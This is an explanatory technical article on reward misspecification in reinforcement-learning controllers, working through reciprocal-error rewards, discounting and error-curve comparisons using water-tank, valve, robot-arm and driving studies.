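# Reward misspecification in learned controllers: reciprocal-error rewards, error bands and large penalties

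## How a controller learns from a reward

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward a learning system receives and the behaviour its designer wants. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect higher numbers. Engineers have used this method to build controllers, the devices or programs that hold a physical quantity (a temperature, a flow, the level of water in a tank) near a chosen value. Controllers are convenient for studying the mismatch because the reward is often a formula one or two lines long, and with some care one can work out on paper which behaviour earns the most under it.

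### The feedback loop

An engineer picks a setpoint for the tank, which is the value the level should have, say 10. A sensor measures the actual level, and the error, e, is the setpoint minus the measurement. (Its size without the sign is |e|.) The controller turns the error into a command for the pump, the pump changes the level, the sensor measures again, and the loop repeats. The error that remains once the level has settled is the steady-state error.

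Industry mostly closes this loop with a PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Siraskar (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves*, cites a 2002 estimate that PID covers more than 95% of industrial controllers. The command is a weighted sum of three quantities:

$$u(t) = K_p\, e + K_i \int e \, dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term is proportional to the present error, the second to the error accumulated so far, and the third to how fast the error is changing.

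The tank shows why the controller needs the second, integral term. In MathWorks' *watertank Simulink Model*, a documentation page for the company's Simulink engineering software, water enters at a rate proportional to the pump voltage and leaves through a hole in the base at a rate proportional to the square root of the level. The pump therefore needs a steady voltage to hold any level. A controller with only the first term applies no voltage at zero error, so the level falls until the error is large enough to produce an inflow that balances the outflow, and then stays too low. The integral term keeps growing while the level is too low, so it eventually supplies the steady voltage.

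With PID, the engineer fixes the form of the rule and tunes three gains, whereas with reinforcement learning the engineer leaves the rule open and supplies a measure of success. The control loop is the same, and MathWorks' *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems Applications* matches the terms. The policy (the learned rule for choosing an action in each state) is the controller. The environment is everything that is not the controller, including sensor noise and even the calculation of the error. The reward is a function of the error or of another performance measure.

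### Reward, return and discount

At each time step the learner receives an observation and chooses an action, and one step later it receives a reward, which is a single number. What it maximises is the return, the sum of rewards over time. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard 2018 textbook, define it with later rewards weighted less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

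The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as the next one. If the same reward R arrives at every step forever, the discounted sum is R/(1−γ), so a reward of 10 per step adds up to 100 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.99.

The quantity 1/(1−γ) also serves as a rough horizon, in steps. According to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps, after which the remaining discounted rewards become very small. This is true of a single reward far enough away, but a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and a little over a third of the total weight lies beyond that point. At γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps and the proportions are nearly the same.

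The discount factor γ is part of the objective, though people sometimes treat it as a technical setting to adjust until training works. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a small example with two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 at once. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². Setting this return equal to 10 shows that, with the rewards unchanged, the right branch is better when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, and the left branch is better outside that range. When γ is low, the 50 is discounted too heavily to beat the immediate 10. When γ is high, the −50 cancels most of the 50. In between, the 50 keeps enough of its value, and the −50 loses enough, for the right branch to return more than 10.

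For a physical plant, it helps to convert the horizon into seconds. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) sets γ = 1 − Δt/T, where T is the physical time the controller should consider and Δt is the length of a step. The same paper notes that a long horizon makes learning harder because more actions could have contributed to any given reward.

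Training usually proceeds in separate runs, called episodes. Each episode ends at a time limit or when an event occurs that the designer has declared final. If such an event ends the episode early, this is called termination. Sutton and Barto treat termination as entry into a state that the system can never leave and that yields only zero reward. A terminated learner therefore receives none of the later rewards, good or bad, that it would have received if the episode had continued.

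### Actor and critic

Both controllers discussed below use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains two neural networks at the same time. The actor is the policy, which takes in an observation and outputs a command. The critic takes in an observation and a command and estimates the return from that point on.

In rough outline, the actor outputs a command during training, and the software adds random noise so that commands the actor would not have produced also get tried. After the plant responds, the software stores the observation, the command, the reward and the next observation in a large memory. It then draws a batch of stored steps and corrects the critic by moving each estimate towards the reward received plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next step. This works because the return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next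 step. Finally, the software adjusts the actor's weights slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

The designer's goals enter this procedure mainly through the reward used to correct the critic, which is the only part of the update that carries information about the purpose of the valve or the tank. Training adjusts the actor to increase the critic's estimate of the return rather than the true return, so with a poor critic it can arrive at a different policy from the one the reward formula makes best. Knowing which policy maximises the return is therefore not enough to establish what a trained controller does.

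### The water tank

The first running example is a tutorial. MathWorks' *Water Tank Custom Simulink Environment for Reinforcement Learning* takes the tank described above, removes its PI controller (a PID without the derivative term) and puts a DDPG agent in its place. The agent observes three things: the water level, the error and the accumulated error. Its command is a flow rate between 0 and 1, which the model scales before passing it to the pump. The reward at each step is a sum of three parts:

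- +10 if |e| is below 0.1
- −1 if |e| is 0.1 or more
- −100 if the level reaches 0 or 20, in which case the episode also terminates

The parts of the reward are added together, so a run that hits a limit with a large error receives −101 on its last step. Each training episode has a new random setpoint and starting level, both centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 3.

In MathWorks' *Control Water Level in a Tank Using a DDPG Agent*, each step lasts one second and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so the rough horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is also 100 steps. Training stops when the average total reward over five test runs reaches 900. In a validation run that starts at level 1 with a setpoint of 10, the trained agent earns a total reward of 978, and MathWorks reports that it tracks the setpoint within 5 seconds.

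A full 100-step run with every step inside the band scores 1,000. Each step outside the band lowers the score by 11, because the controller misses the reward of 10 and receives a penalty of 1. A score of 978 therefore means two steps were outside the band, and the score of 890 for another sample run on the environment page means ten were. These scores are undiscounted sums, but the learner maximises the discounted sum, which is about 634 for a perfect run.

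### The valve

The second example is Siraskar's study, a full experiment with a PID controller for comparison. The plant is a simulated control valve feeding a simulated industrial process. Real valves stick, so the simulated valve moves only when the command differs from its present position by more than 8.4 units, and it then stops about 3.5 units short of the command. The process downstream is slow (a time constant of about 156) and responds only after a delay of 2.5. As with the tank, the agent observes the measured value, the error and the accumulated error. The discount factor is 0.9, which gives a horizon of about 10 steps. This is short compared with the 150 steps that Siraskar gives for a full episode.

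Siraskar writes down two rewards. The first has the same discrete form as the tank's: +10 if |e| is below an allowable margin Δ, −1 if it is not, and −100 if the flow falls to zero or exceeds its maximum. The second keeps the −100 and replaces the rest with a reciprocal:

$$R = \frac{1}{e + \lambda}$$

where λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Taken literally the formula would give negative rewards whenever the flow overshot the setpoint by more than λ, since e would then be negative. But Siraskar's text speaks of the reciprocal of the *absolute* error, so the sensible reading is 1/(|e|+λ), a reward that grows as the error shrinks. The final controller used this hybrid of reciprocal and penalty. The paper gives no value for λ or Δ, which is a pity, because λ sets the highest reward available (1/λ, at zero error) and hence how large a penalty of 100 really is.

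Siraskar ran 163 training trials, some lasting 20,000 episodes and more than 20 hours, and many never reached a stable learning curve. Siraskar then found by accident that the agent stabilised quickly when the time delay was set to zero, and developed this into a staged scheme called Graded Learning. The agent first learns to control an easy plant, with a delay of 0.1 and a tenth of the full friction, then carries its network weights over to progressively harder plants until it reaches the full delay and friction. Training through all the stages took 8,430 episodes and about 39 hours.

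The result was a controller with real strengths. Asked to hold a constant flow of 100, it settled in about 220 seconds with almost no overshoot, while the PID controller overshot badly and needed about 700. It also followed an unfamiliar pattern of setpoints more closely than the PID did. (The PID's gains came from MATLAB's automatic tuning, so this is a comparison with a reasonable PID controller and not necessarily with the best one.)

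The learned controller's output also had small oscillations where the PID's was smooth, and Siraskar points out that these could shorten the life of a mechanical valve. To find the cause, Siraskar reduced the time delay and the friction a hundredfold, separately and together. The oscillations vanished when both were reduced, and the delay was mainly responsible. Siraskar concludes that the learning technique did not introduce the oscillations, which seems a little strong. The experiment varied the plant and held the controller fixed, so it shows when this controller oscillates, but not whether one trained on another reward would have handled the same delay more smoothly. Siraskar also suggests further research into reward functions that would prevent the noisy behaviour.

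The paper's results on disturbances are mixed, although its abstract gives the advantage to PID. Noise added at the controller's input visibly disturbed the learned controller but barely affected the PID. Noise added between the controller and the valve had the opposite effect, and noise at the output affected both equally.

The worst result came from a process with different dynamics, where the learned controller's output stuck at about 35 and stayed there when Siraskar lowered the setpoints. The PID moved between levels, though with significant error. Siraskar calls the learned controller's failure a severe limitation and does not diagnose it. The command may simply have hit a ceiling. In the long run, the training process multiplied the valve position by about 3.8 and the new one multiplied it by 1, so a valve position that gave a flow of 35 on the new process would have given about 134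 on the old one, which is above the level of 100 in the first test. This is a guess from the published equations, and it would not by itself explain the increased oscillation at the lower setpoints.

Siraskar reports no comparison between controllers that differ only in their reward, so we can't tell whether the reciprocal reward caused the fast settling, the ripples or the stuck output.

### Where intention and return part

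Sutton and Barto say it is critical that rewards "truly indicate what we want accomplished", because the learner maximises its reward. They give the example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which might learn to capture pieces at the cost of losing the game. The designer thought of captures as a means to winning, but the return has no term for winning.

A reward can also go wrong by leaving something out. In one of their exercises a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discount, and shows no improvement. Under that rule an escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand have the same return of 1. The designer wanted speed and never said so. (A discount factor below 1 would make the faster escape worth more, which is another reason to count γ as part of the specification.)

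Rewards for controllers are prone to this kind of omission because engineers want many things from a controller: a small error, a quick response, little overshoot, low wear and some margin from dangerous levels. The valve and tank rewards depend on the error and on whether the measured value has crossed a limit, but not on the command or the valve's movement. In Siraskar's valve model, a command that jitters within the sticking range doesn't move the valve, so the flow, error and reward stay the same. A policy that jitters this way therefore earns exactly the same return as one that holds still, although a plant engineer would prefer the one that holds still. The equal returns follow from the published equations, but nobody has reported a controller that jitters this way.

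## What a reciprocal-error reward favours

The reciprocal-error reward can encourage needless movement, not just fail to penalise it. Under some conditions, a controller whose error swings back and forth receives more reward than one that holds a small constant error, because of the shape of the reward curve.

### A spike with long tails

With the absolute value in place, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{|e| + \lambda}$$

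The reward 1/(|e|+λ) peaks at 1/λ when the error is zero and falls to half of that when |e| equals λ. Its slope, the reward gained per unit of error removed, is 1/(|e|+λ)². The table uses λ = 0.01 as an illustration.

| Size of error | Reward per step | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 9.09 | 82.6 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

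Siraskar chose the reciprocal so that the controller would learn "to drive the error lower and lower", and the slope column shows why one might expect it to. Cutting the error by 0.05 raises the reward by about 7.6 if the error was 0.1, but by only 0.0005 if it was 10, so the same improvement earns about 15,000 times more reward near the setpoint. Under −|e| it earns the same everywhere, and under −e² it earns about 130 times less near the setpoint, which is a drawback if the engineer cares about the last tenth of a unit. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) cites earlier work in which quadratic rewards left notable steady-state errors and absolute-value rewards left smaller ones. The reciprocal puts even more emphasis on reducing small errors than the absolute value does.

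A reciprocal-error reward gives a learner exploring far from the setpoint almost no indication of which way to go. Reducing the error from 100 to 99 raises the reward by 0.0001.

The best policy still heads for the setpoint, even when the error is large. With the valve study's discount factor of 0.9, holding zero error forever is worth 1,000. If getting there takes 50 steps, it is still worth about 5, compared with 0.1 for staying at an error of 100 forever. But the critic can't account for the peak in reward until the learner has come across it. Siraskar started each training episode at a random flow, which helps because some episodes begin close to the target.

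### Why variation pays

The reward curve is convex on each side of zero, flattening out as the error grows. The average of the rewards at two different errors on the same side is therefore higher than the reward at their average. For example, an error that alternates between 0 and 2 on successive steps earns a higher average reward than a steady error of 1, even though the average size of the error is the same.

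| Reward | Alternating between 0 and 2 | Steady error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal, λ = 0.01 | 50.2 | 0.99 |
| Negative absolute error | −1 | −1 |
| Negative squared error | −2 | −1 |

The reciprocal reward scores the alternating controller about fifty times higher than the steady one, although their average absolute errors are equal and the steady controller has the lower average squared error. Even a controller that is wrong by 100 on 99 steps and exactly right on the hundredth averages a reward of 1.01 per step, slightly more than the steady controller, which is never off by more than 1.

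These cases exaggerate the effect because the error jumps exactly to zero and stays there for a whole step. A slow process can't jump like that. A more realistic error sweeps at an even rate from +1 to −1 and back. Its average reciprocal reward is the natural logarithm of 101, or about 4.6, which is higher than the reward for any steady error above 0.21. Under −|e|, the sweep beats steady errors above 0.5, and under −e², those above 0.58. All three rewards therefore favour the sweep over a large enough steady error, but the reciprocal reward does so at a much smaller error than the other two.

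Convexity is also useful because it can make a learner explore. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) describes PILCO, a method that learns a probabilistic model of the plant and predicts a spread of possible future states. Its cost levels off far from the target. When the predicted state is far away, a wide spread has a lower average cost than a narrow one because part of it reaches the low-cost region, so the learner explores. Close to the target, a narrow spread has the lower average cost, and the learner stops exploring. PILCO's cost is rounded near the target, so this reversal happens at some distance from it. The reciprocal reward has no rounded region, so a small enough spread raises the average reward at any mean error except zero, where spread lowers it.

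### When oscillation is the best policy

If the plant can hold zero error, none of this matters in the long run. A controller that does so receives the maximum reward, 1/λ, on every step, while an oscillating one receives less whenever it leaves the setpoint. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, prove a more general version for any bounded reward with a single maximum at the target. They show that if two trajectories match except during an interval when one stays near the target and the other is away from it, the one that stays near always has the higher return, even though the reward doesn't penalise velocity. The reciprocal reward meets their conditions as long as λ is above zero.

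They also trained controllers on seven simulated tasks, including swinging up a pendulum on a cart, flying a quadcopter and moving a robot arm. With no velocity penalty at all, the controllers learned to reach the target, brake and stay there in every task. None of the rewards was a reciprocal. But the quadcopter and arm rewards include a term in the hyperbolic tangent of the distance, which is also convex away from the target and has a sharp point at it, and those controllers still learned to hold still. (The slope of that term at the target is 3.75 per unit, a long way from 10,000.)

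Zhang and colleagues prove that in a mechanical system with no damping of its own, a smooth policy that receives positions but not velocities cannot make the system settle at the target. The system may still pass through the target often, and under a reciprocal reward those passes would earn a great deal. Neither the water tank nor the valve's process is such a system, because both settle by themselves when the command is constant.

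Oscillation may be the best policy when the plant can't hold zero error, because the alternative is then a steady error. Valve friction looks like an obvious cause of this. The simulated valve has a sticking range of 8.4 units and stops 3.5 units short, so its smallest possible move is about 4.9 units. A move of that size eventually changes the flow by about 18.6, so the controller can't make a small correction in a single move.

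The controller can still reach the exact position in two moves, by pushing the valve well past it and then bringing it back to that position, where friction holds it. Siraskar describes a 2018 PID design by di Capaci and Scali that does this, and notes that it depends heavily on accurate friction estimates. Friction in the simulated valve therefore makes exact holding difficult but not impossible. The same is true of the delay, which doesn't affect a constant flow but makes disturbances much harder to cancel because the controller detects them too late. When disturbances arrive, or friction drifts as the valve wears, exact holding is impossible, and a flow that keeps sweeping through the setpoint can then earn more reward than one that stays slightly off it.

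It is unknown whether the ripples in the valve study arose this way. They depend on delay and friction, which fits this account, but delayed feedback can cause ripples under any reward.

Control theorists have studied the general question for some time under the name of economic model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans ahead to minimise a running cost that need not be lowest at a setpoint. *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (2019) treats the problem of when it is best to operate a plant at rest and when a repeating cycle, or something more complicated, is better. The main tool is an inequality called dissipativity. Write ℓ for the cost of a step, ℓₛ for the cost of the best resting point, and x and x⁺ for the state before and after the step. Rest is optimal on average if there is some bounded function S of the state such that, at every step,

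$$\ell - \ell_s \ge S(x^+) - S(x)$$

The right-hand side sums to zero around any closed cycle, so if the inequality holds, no cycle can have a lower average cost than resting. For the reciprocal reward (with cost −R) and a plant that can hold zero error, S = 0 satisfies the inequality because no step earns more than the peak reward. If the smallest error the plant can hold is 1, then ℓₛ is −0.99, and no S satisfies the inequality if a cycle reaches zero error often enough.

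*On stability and non-averaged performance of economic MPC with terminal conditions* (2026) gives an example in which the state x and the command u both lie between −1 and 1, each step adds u to x, and the cost per step is 2(2|x| − x² − u²) + 1. Resting at zero has a cost of 1 per step, the lowest of any resting point. Moving from −1 through 0 to 1 and back has costs of 1, −1, 1 and −1, which average zero. The example differs from the reciprocal reward in that its −u² term rewards movement directly, whereas the reciprocal rewards only where the movement leads.

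Sometimes the engineer wants the cycle. In a chemical reactor simulated in *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (2020), varying the input produced 5% more than steady operation. When the objective also included a penalty for moving the input, whose size changed during the run, the gain fell to 2.8%, and for part of the time steady operation became the best choice. The valve reward does not include a penalty for moving the input.

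### What λ decides

The small constant λ avoids division by zero, but it also determines how strongly the reward favours zero error. One step at zero error earns as much reward as 1 + |e|/λ steps at error e. For an error of 1, that is 101 steps when λ = 0.01, 11 when λ = 0.1 and 2 when λ = 1. The reward for a single step at an error of 1 changes far less across these values, from 0.99 to 0.91 to 0.5, so λ mainly affects how much the controller gains by removing the last small error.

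This affects which controller is best even when the plant can hold zero. Suppose one controller reaches an error of 0.05 immediately and stays there, while another waits at an error of 10 for some steps and then holds zero exactly. Most plant engineers would choose the first, and I suspect they would do so even if the wait were short. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.01, the second has the higher return for any wait of up to 17 steps. With λ = 0.1, the limit drops to 3 steps.

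The constant λ also has the same units as the error. A λ of 0.01 is a thousandth of the tank's typical setpoint of 10 and a ten-thousandth of the valve test's setpoint of 100. If an engineer switches from metres to centimetres without changing the value of λ, the spike becomes a hundred times narrower.

### Noise in the measured error

A reward spike of width 0.01 is only useful if the sensor can resolve errors that small. Suppose the true error is zero and the sensor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The measured error then falls within 0.01 of zero on about 8% of steps. The reward is 50 or more on those steps and lower, often much lower, on the rest. The average is about 20 per step, even though the controller is holding the plant at zero error.

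The noise also shrinks the incentive to be accurate. Without noise, a true error of zero earns 91 more per step than a true error of 0.1, but with noise the difference is about 5. The learner has to detect this difference among rewards that vary randomly from around 3 to 100.

Making λ smaller doesn't solve the problem. Reducing it to 0.001 raises the peak reward from 100 to 1,000 but raises the noisy average at zero error only from about 20 to about 37, so it mostly adds scatter. A sensible starting point is therefore a λ no smaller than the standard deviation of the noise. A simulator can instead compute the reward from the true level while giving the policy only the noisy measurement, but this isn't possible on a real plant, where the true level isn't available.

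### The missing absolute value

The valve paper's printed formula, 1/(e+λ), is probably a misprint, because the text refers to the absolute error. The formula is still worth working through, since a programmer could easily leave out the absolute value in code.

The error is negative when the flow is too high. With λ = 0.01, the printed reward climbs to 100 as the flow rises to the setpoint from below, just as the correct one does, but it keeps climbing after the flow passes the setpoint. The reward is 200 when the flow is 0.005 too high and 1,000 when it is 0.009 too high. At exactly 0.01 the formula divides by zero, and at 0.011 the reward is −1,000. No policy is best under this formula, since a controller can always earn more by bringing the excess flow closer to 0.01 without reaching it.

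Further above the setpoint, the reward rises as the error grows. A flow 1 unit too high earns −1.01 and one 10 units too high earns −0.1, and the reward keeps rising until the flow reaches its upper limit and the −100 applies. Noise makes the problem worse. Siraskar's basic test adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the setpoint. Under the printed formula, such noise would push the error back and forth across the edge, and the average reward would never settle.

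Training on such a signal seems unlikely to have produced a stable controller, which is another reason to trust the text over the formula. The controller's small overshoot doesn't show which version was used, since both discourage overshoot. Some designers deliberately treat the two sides differently. Siraskar describes a 2013 throttle-valve controller by Bischoff and colleagues whose cost rises sharply as soon as the valve overshoots, because overshoot makes the engine's torque jerk. That cost levels off at a finite value, so it avoids the problem at the edge.

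### Paying the reciprocal only near the target

Several designs keep the reciprocal but limit when the learner receives it. Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller*, train a network to adjust the three gains of a PID controller. When the error is below 0.05, the reward includes a bonus of

$$\frac{0.1}{|e| + 0.05}$$

and at larger errors the bonus is zero. It jumps to 1 at the edge of the gate and rises to 2 at zero error, so being exactly right is worth only twice as much as being barely inside. Other terms do the work further out: one penalises any increase in the squared error, and two more penalise the error itself, up to a cap. This deals with the weak signal far from the setpoint.

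Even with the gate, a varying error can earn more than a steady one. A steady error of 0.06 earns no bonus, while an error alternating between 0 and 0.12 earns an average bonus of 1. How much this matters depends on the weights of the other terms, but a controller can gain at most 2 per step this way. Ma and Zhang also blend each new action with earlier ones to damp oscillation. In their experiments, they switch this smoothing and a forecasting step on and off, but not the bonus, so the effect of the bonus alone is unknown.

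In *FindView* (2023), an agent turns a camera to match a target view and receives a reciprocal-error reward, α/(error + β), only when it declares that it has stopped. Passing through the target earns nothing from this term, so the term does not reward oscillation. This method does not suit a tank controller, which has no point at which it declares its task finished.

A gate can also create a new loophole. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Environment for Particle Robot Navigation and Object Manipulation* (2022), the reward for each step is the distance moved towards the goal. Within a threshold distance d of the goal, the software multiplies this by d and divides it by the distance remaining *after* the step. If d = 1, moving from 0.5 away to 0.1 away gives a reward of 0.4/0.1, or 4, and moving back gives −0.4/0.5, or −0.8. The robot ends up where it started with a net reward of 3.2, and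 it can repeat the trip until the episode ends. The net reward shrinks quickly as the steps get smaller, and ending the episode on arrival would limit it further. This follows from the formula alone, and the paper reports no robot that behaves this way.

### Bounded curves, and the nearest thing to a comparison

Other designs replace the reciprocal with a curve whose height and width the engineer can set separately. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses terms of the form k₁·exp(−k₂|e|), where k₁ sets the height and k₂ the width. According to the paper, this shape avoids punishing small deviations, which is a little odd because the curve, like the reciprocal, is steepest at zero. It is also convex on each side of zero, so a varying error can still earn more reward on average than a steady error of the same average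 size. The same reward subtracts a penalty for rapid changes in the commands, which discourages oscillation.

The Gaussian curve exp(−δe²) is flat at the top and gives small oscillations around the target no advantage over a small steady error of the same average size. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) adds two such curves, a wide one to guide the early response and a narrow one for steady-state accuracy. This addresses the reciprocal's problems at both large and small errors but adds constants to tune.

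Some evidence from training suggests that a sharp reward also needs a penalty on movement. *A Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach To Maneuver A Quadrotor* (2021) uses a hyperbolic tangent of the distance, which is steep near the goal and flat far away. In early experiments without a penalty on changes in rotor speed, the controller changed the speeds too rapidly. It stayed stable for a training episode but became unstable in longer tests. The paper doesn't report the same experiment with a gentler curve, so it is unclear whether the curve's shape caused the problem.

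No published experiment seems to train the same controller once on 1/(|e|+λ) and once on another curve. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of benchmark problems for process control, compares absolute, squared and sparse rewards but not reciprocal ones. The closest experiment is in *Reinforcement learning for efficient and robust multi-setpoint and multi-trajectory tracking in bioprocesses* (Espinel-Ríos, Avalos and colleagues, 2025). It simulates two strains of bacteria sharing a bioreactor, with coloured light controlling each strain's growth rate, and the controller has to hold both populations at chosen levels. The reward is the product of β/(β+e²) for each population, so the controller scores well only if both are near their targets.

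Espinel-Ríos and colleagues tested this reward with three values of β and four ways of weighting the final step, and compared it with a quadratic reward on four pairs of setpoints. The quadratic reward consistently ranked among the worst. The reciprocal versions that gave a reward only at the final step also did poorly, sometimes worse than the quadratic one. The best results came with β at 9 and 27, the two smoother settings. They attribute this to gentler updates during training.

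This result does not support the valve reward. The multiplication could account for much of the advantage, as the paper argues, and the reward curve has a different shape. With β = 27, the reward falls to half its maximum at an error of about 5.2 grams per litre, while the setpoints lie between 1 and 6. The curve is flat at zero error and concave out to an error of 3, so in that range a steady error earns more than a varying one of the same average size. Over most of the errors that mattered, the winning reciprocal reward behaved much like a quadratic reward with a lower bound. Even the narrowest version tested, with β = 3, fell to half only at an error of 1.7.

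## How other error curves changed what controllers learned

Experimenters have compared quadratic, absolute-value and square-root rewards. These differ most near zero error, where the slope of e² falls to zero, the slope of |e| stays constant, and the slope of √|e| grows without limit. If only steepness near the setpoint mattered, the square root would leave the smallest steady-state error.

### Three curves on a robot arm

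*On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control* (Engel and Babuška, 2014) uses a small arm with one motor-driven joint. The controller has to lift a 55-gram payload from hanging straight down to horizontal and hold it there. It chooses a voltage between −10 and 10 every 0.02 seconds, and a trial lasts 100 steps. Engel and Babuška ran 50 experiments of 200 trials for each reward. Their controller has an actor and a critic, like the valve and tank controllers, but it also learns a model of the arm and uses that model to improve the actor.

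The quadratic reward is

$$R = -5e^2 - 0.1\,\omega^2$$

where e is the error in the angle, in radians, and ω is the arm's speed in radians per second. The other two rewards keep the weights and replace both squares with absolute values, or with the square roots of absolute values. None of them penalises voltage. The arm needs a steady voltage to stay horizontal (about 4 volts, going by the published constants), so a voltage penalty would itself pull the arm off target.

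| Reward | Mean steady-state error | Rise time of learning | Settling time of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.1416 (about 8°) | 20 s | 136 s |
| Absolute value | 0.0452 (about 2.6°) | 60 s | 142 s |
| Square root | 0.2492 (about 14°) | unstable | unstable |

The errors are averages over the last 25 steps, and the times are in seconds of practice, at two seconds per trial. The absolute-value reward cut the steady-state error by two-thirds and gave a faster response, but early learning took three times as long.

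The square-root curve did worst on average, but its results varied between experiments. Some ended with negligible error, while in others the arm kept oscillating or stopped away from the target. Engel and Babuška say they don't know why learning was unstable. Whatever the cause, a designer can't count on removing an offset just by making the curve sharper.

### Where the quadratic return goes

To explain the offset, Engel and Babuška took one response learned under the quadratic reward and scored it under all three curves. The first ten or so steps, when the arm is far from the target and moving fast, contribute more than 90% of the discounted return under the quadratic reward, about 60% under the absolute-value reward and about 40% under the square-root reward. The remaining 90 steps, including the whole period when the arm sits off target, therefore contribute less than 10% of the quadratic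 return.

With these weights, one step at 15 radians per second incurs a penalty of 22.5 under the quadratic reward, as much as holding an error of 0.14 for about 230 steps. Under the absolute-value reward, the penalty for that step is 1.5, as much as holding the same error for about two steps.

Discounting then limits the total penalty for a lasting error. Engel and Babuška compare two policies, one that brakes early and ends with a large offset and one that ends almost exactly on target. The first receives a smaller speed penalty early in the trial. Without discounting, the penalty for its offset would eventually exceed that advantage, but discounting keeps the total penalty smaller than the advantage, however long the trial. Suppose, for illustration, that braking early reduces the speed penalty by 5 points at the start and leaves an error of 0.14, which adds a penalty of about 0.1 per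 step. The error penalty would reach 5 points in about 50 steps without discounting. With γ = 0.97, it totals only about 3.3 even if the error lasts forever, so the policy with the offset has the higher return.

The speed term also helps to explain why the absolute-value controller was quicker. At a steady speed, the number of steps in the quarter turn is inversely proportional to the speed. The total speed penalty for the turn therefore rises in proportion to speed with the quadratic curve, stays the same with the absolute-value curve, and falls as speed rises with the square-root curve. At 10 radians per second, the totals are about 79, 8 and 2.5. The experiment changed the curves for speed and error together, so it can't show which change removed the offset.

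The explanation is also incomplete, because it shows that the discounted return can rank a policy with an offset above one without, but not that the *best* policy has an offset. If the arm is resting at an error of 0.14 and moves very slightly closer, the speed penalty is proportional to the square of the distance moved, whereas the gain in reward from the smaller error is proportional to the distance itself and recurs at every later step. For a small enough move the gain is always larger than the penalty, so resting off target is never optimal under this reward. If the controller could set the arm's speed freely, the best policy would remove nearly two-thirds of the remaining error every 7 to 10 steps, for any discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99. A 100-step trial is therefore easily long enough to remove almost all of the error. This calculation ignores the arm's inertia, but the motor is strong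 enough that inertia makes little difference.

Engel and Babuška are probably right that the quadratic reward makes the last correction worth very little, but the learner must also have failed to find a correction that was worth making.

### An optimiser given the same reward

Two driving experiments in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* support this reading. In one, a DDPG agent keeps a set gap behind a car travelling at constant speed. In the other, it moves a car into the next lane. The study also tested the same rewards with a numerical optimiser that does no learning. The table shows the steady-state errors in millimetres.

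| Controller and reward | Following gap | Lane position |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, quadratic | 270 | 23 |
| DDPG, absolute value | 2.9 | 0.055 |
| Optimiser, quadratic | 0.00045 | 0.0024 |

With the quadratic reward, the optimiser left practically no error, while the learner left 27 centimetres. Even so, the learner's total cost for the episode was only about 1.3% higher than the optimiser's (9.24 against 9.12). Under the published weights, a constant 27-centimetre error in the gap over all 600 steps would add only about 0.065 to that cost. Under the absolute-value reward, the same error would add 3.6, out of a total of about 20. A learner that is slightly imprecise everywhere can easily miss the first difference but is much less likely to miss the second. The study reports a single value for each combination, so how much the errors vary between training runs is unknown.

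The absolute-value reward also produced spikes in the rate of change of the car's acceleration, which passengers feel as jerks, and larger fluctuations in the rate of steering. As in the arm experiment, the change of curve applied to every term, including those for the command and its rate of change. With an absolute-value penalty on a rate of change, the total penalty is the same for one abrupt change as for an equal change spread over many steps, whereas a quadratic penalty is much larger for the abrupt one. The spikes may therefore come from the movement terms rather than the error term.

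### Adding up the error

PID control removes an offset by accumulating the error, and several researchers have applied this idea to reinforcement learning. The driving study keeps the quadratic reward and subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the accumulated absolute error. Accumulating from the first step made training very slow and sometimes stopped it from converging, because the large early errors dominated the sum. One version therefore starts accumulating only once the car has roughly settled, at step 125 of 600 in the following task, while another accumulates from the start but gives early errors little weight. The two versions reduced the gap error from 270 millimetres to 7.3 and 9.2 respectively, and the lane error from 23 to 0.18 and 0.49, without the large spikes.

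A few millimetres of extra accuracy, the absolute-value reward's remaining advantage, don't matter to a driver, but smoothness does. The penalty's effect also has less to do with memory than the comparison with PID suggests. Once the accumulated error is above zero, any further error raises its square by an amount roughly proportional to the size of that error. The penalty therefore acts on small errors as an absolute-value reward does, while leaving the movement terms quadratic. However, the agent in the car-following task observes the gap error, the speed difference and the acceleration, but not the accumulated error. Identical observations can therefore earn different rewards, which makes the critic harder to train.

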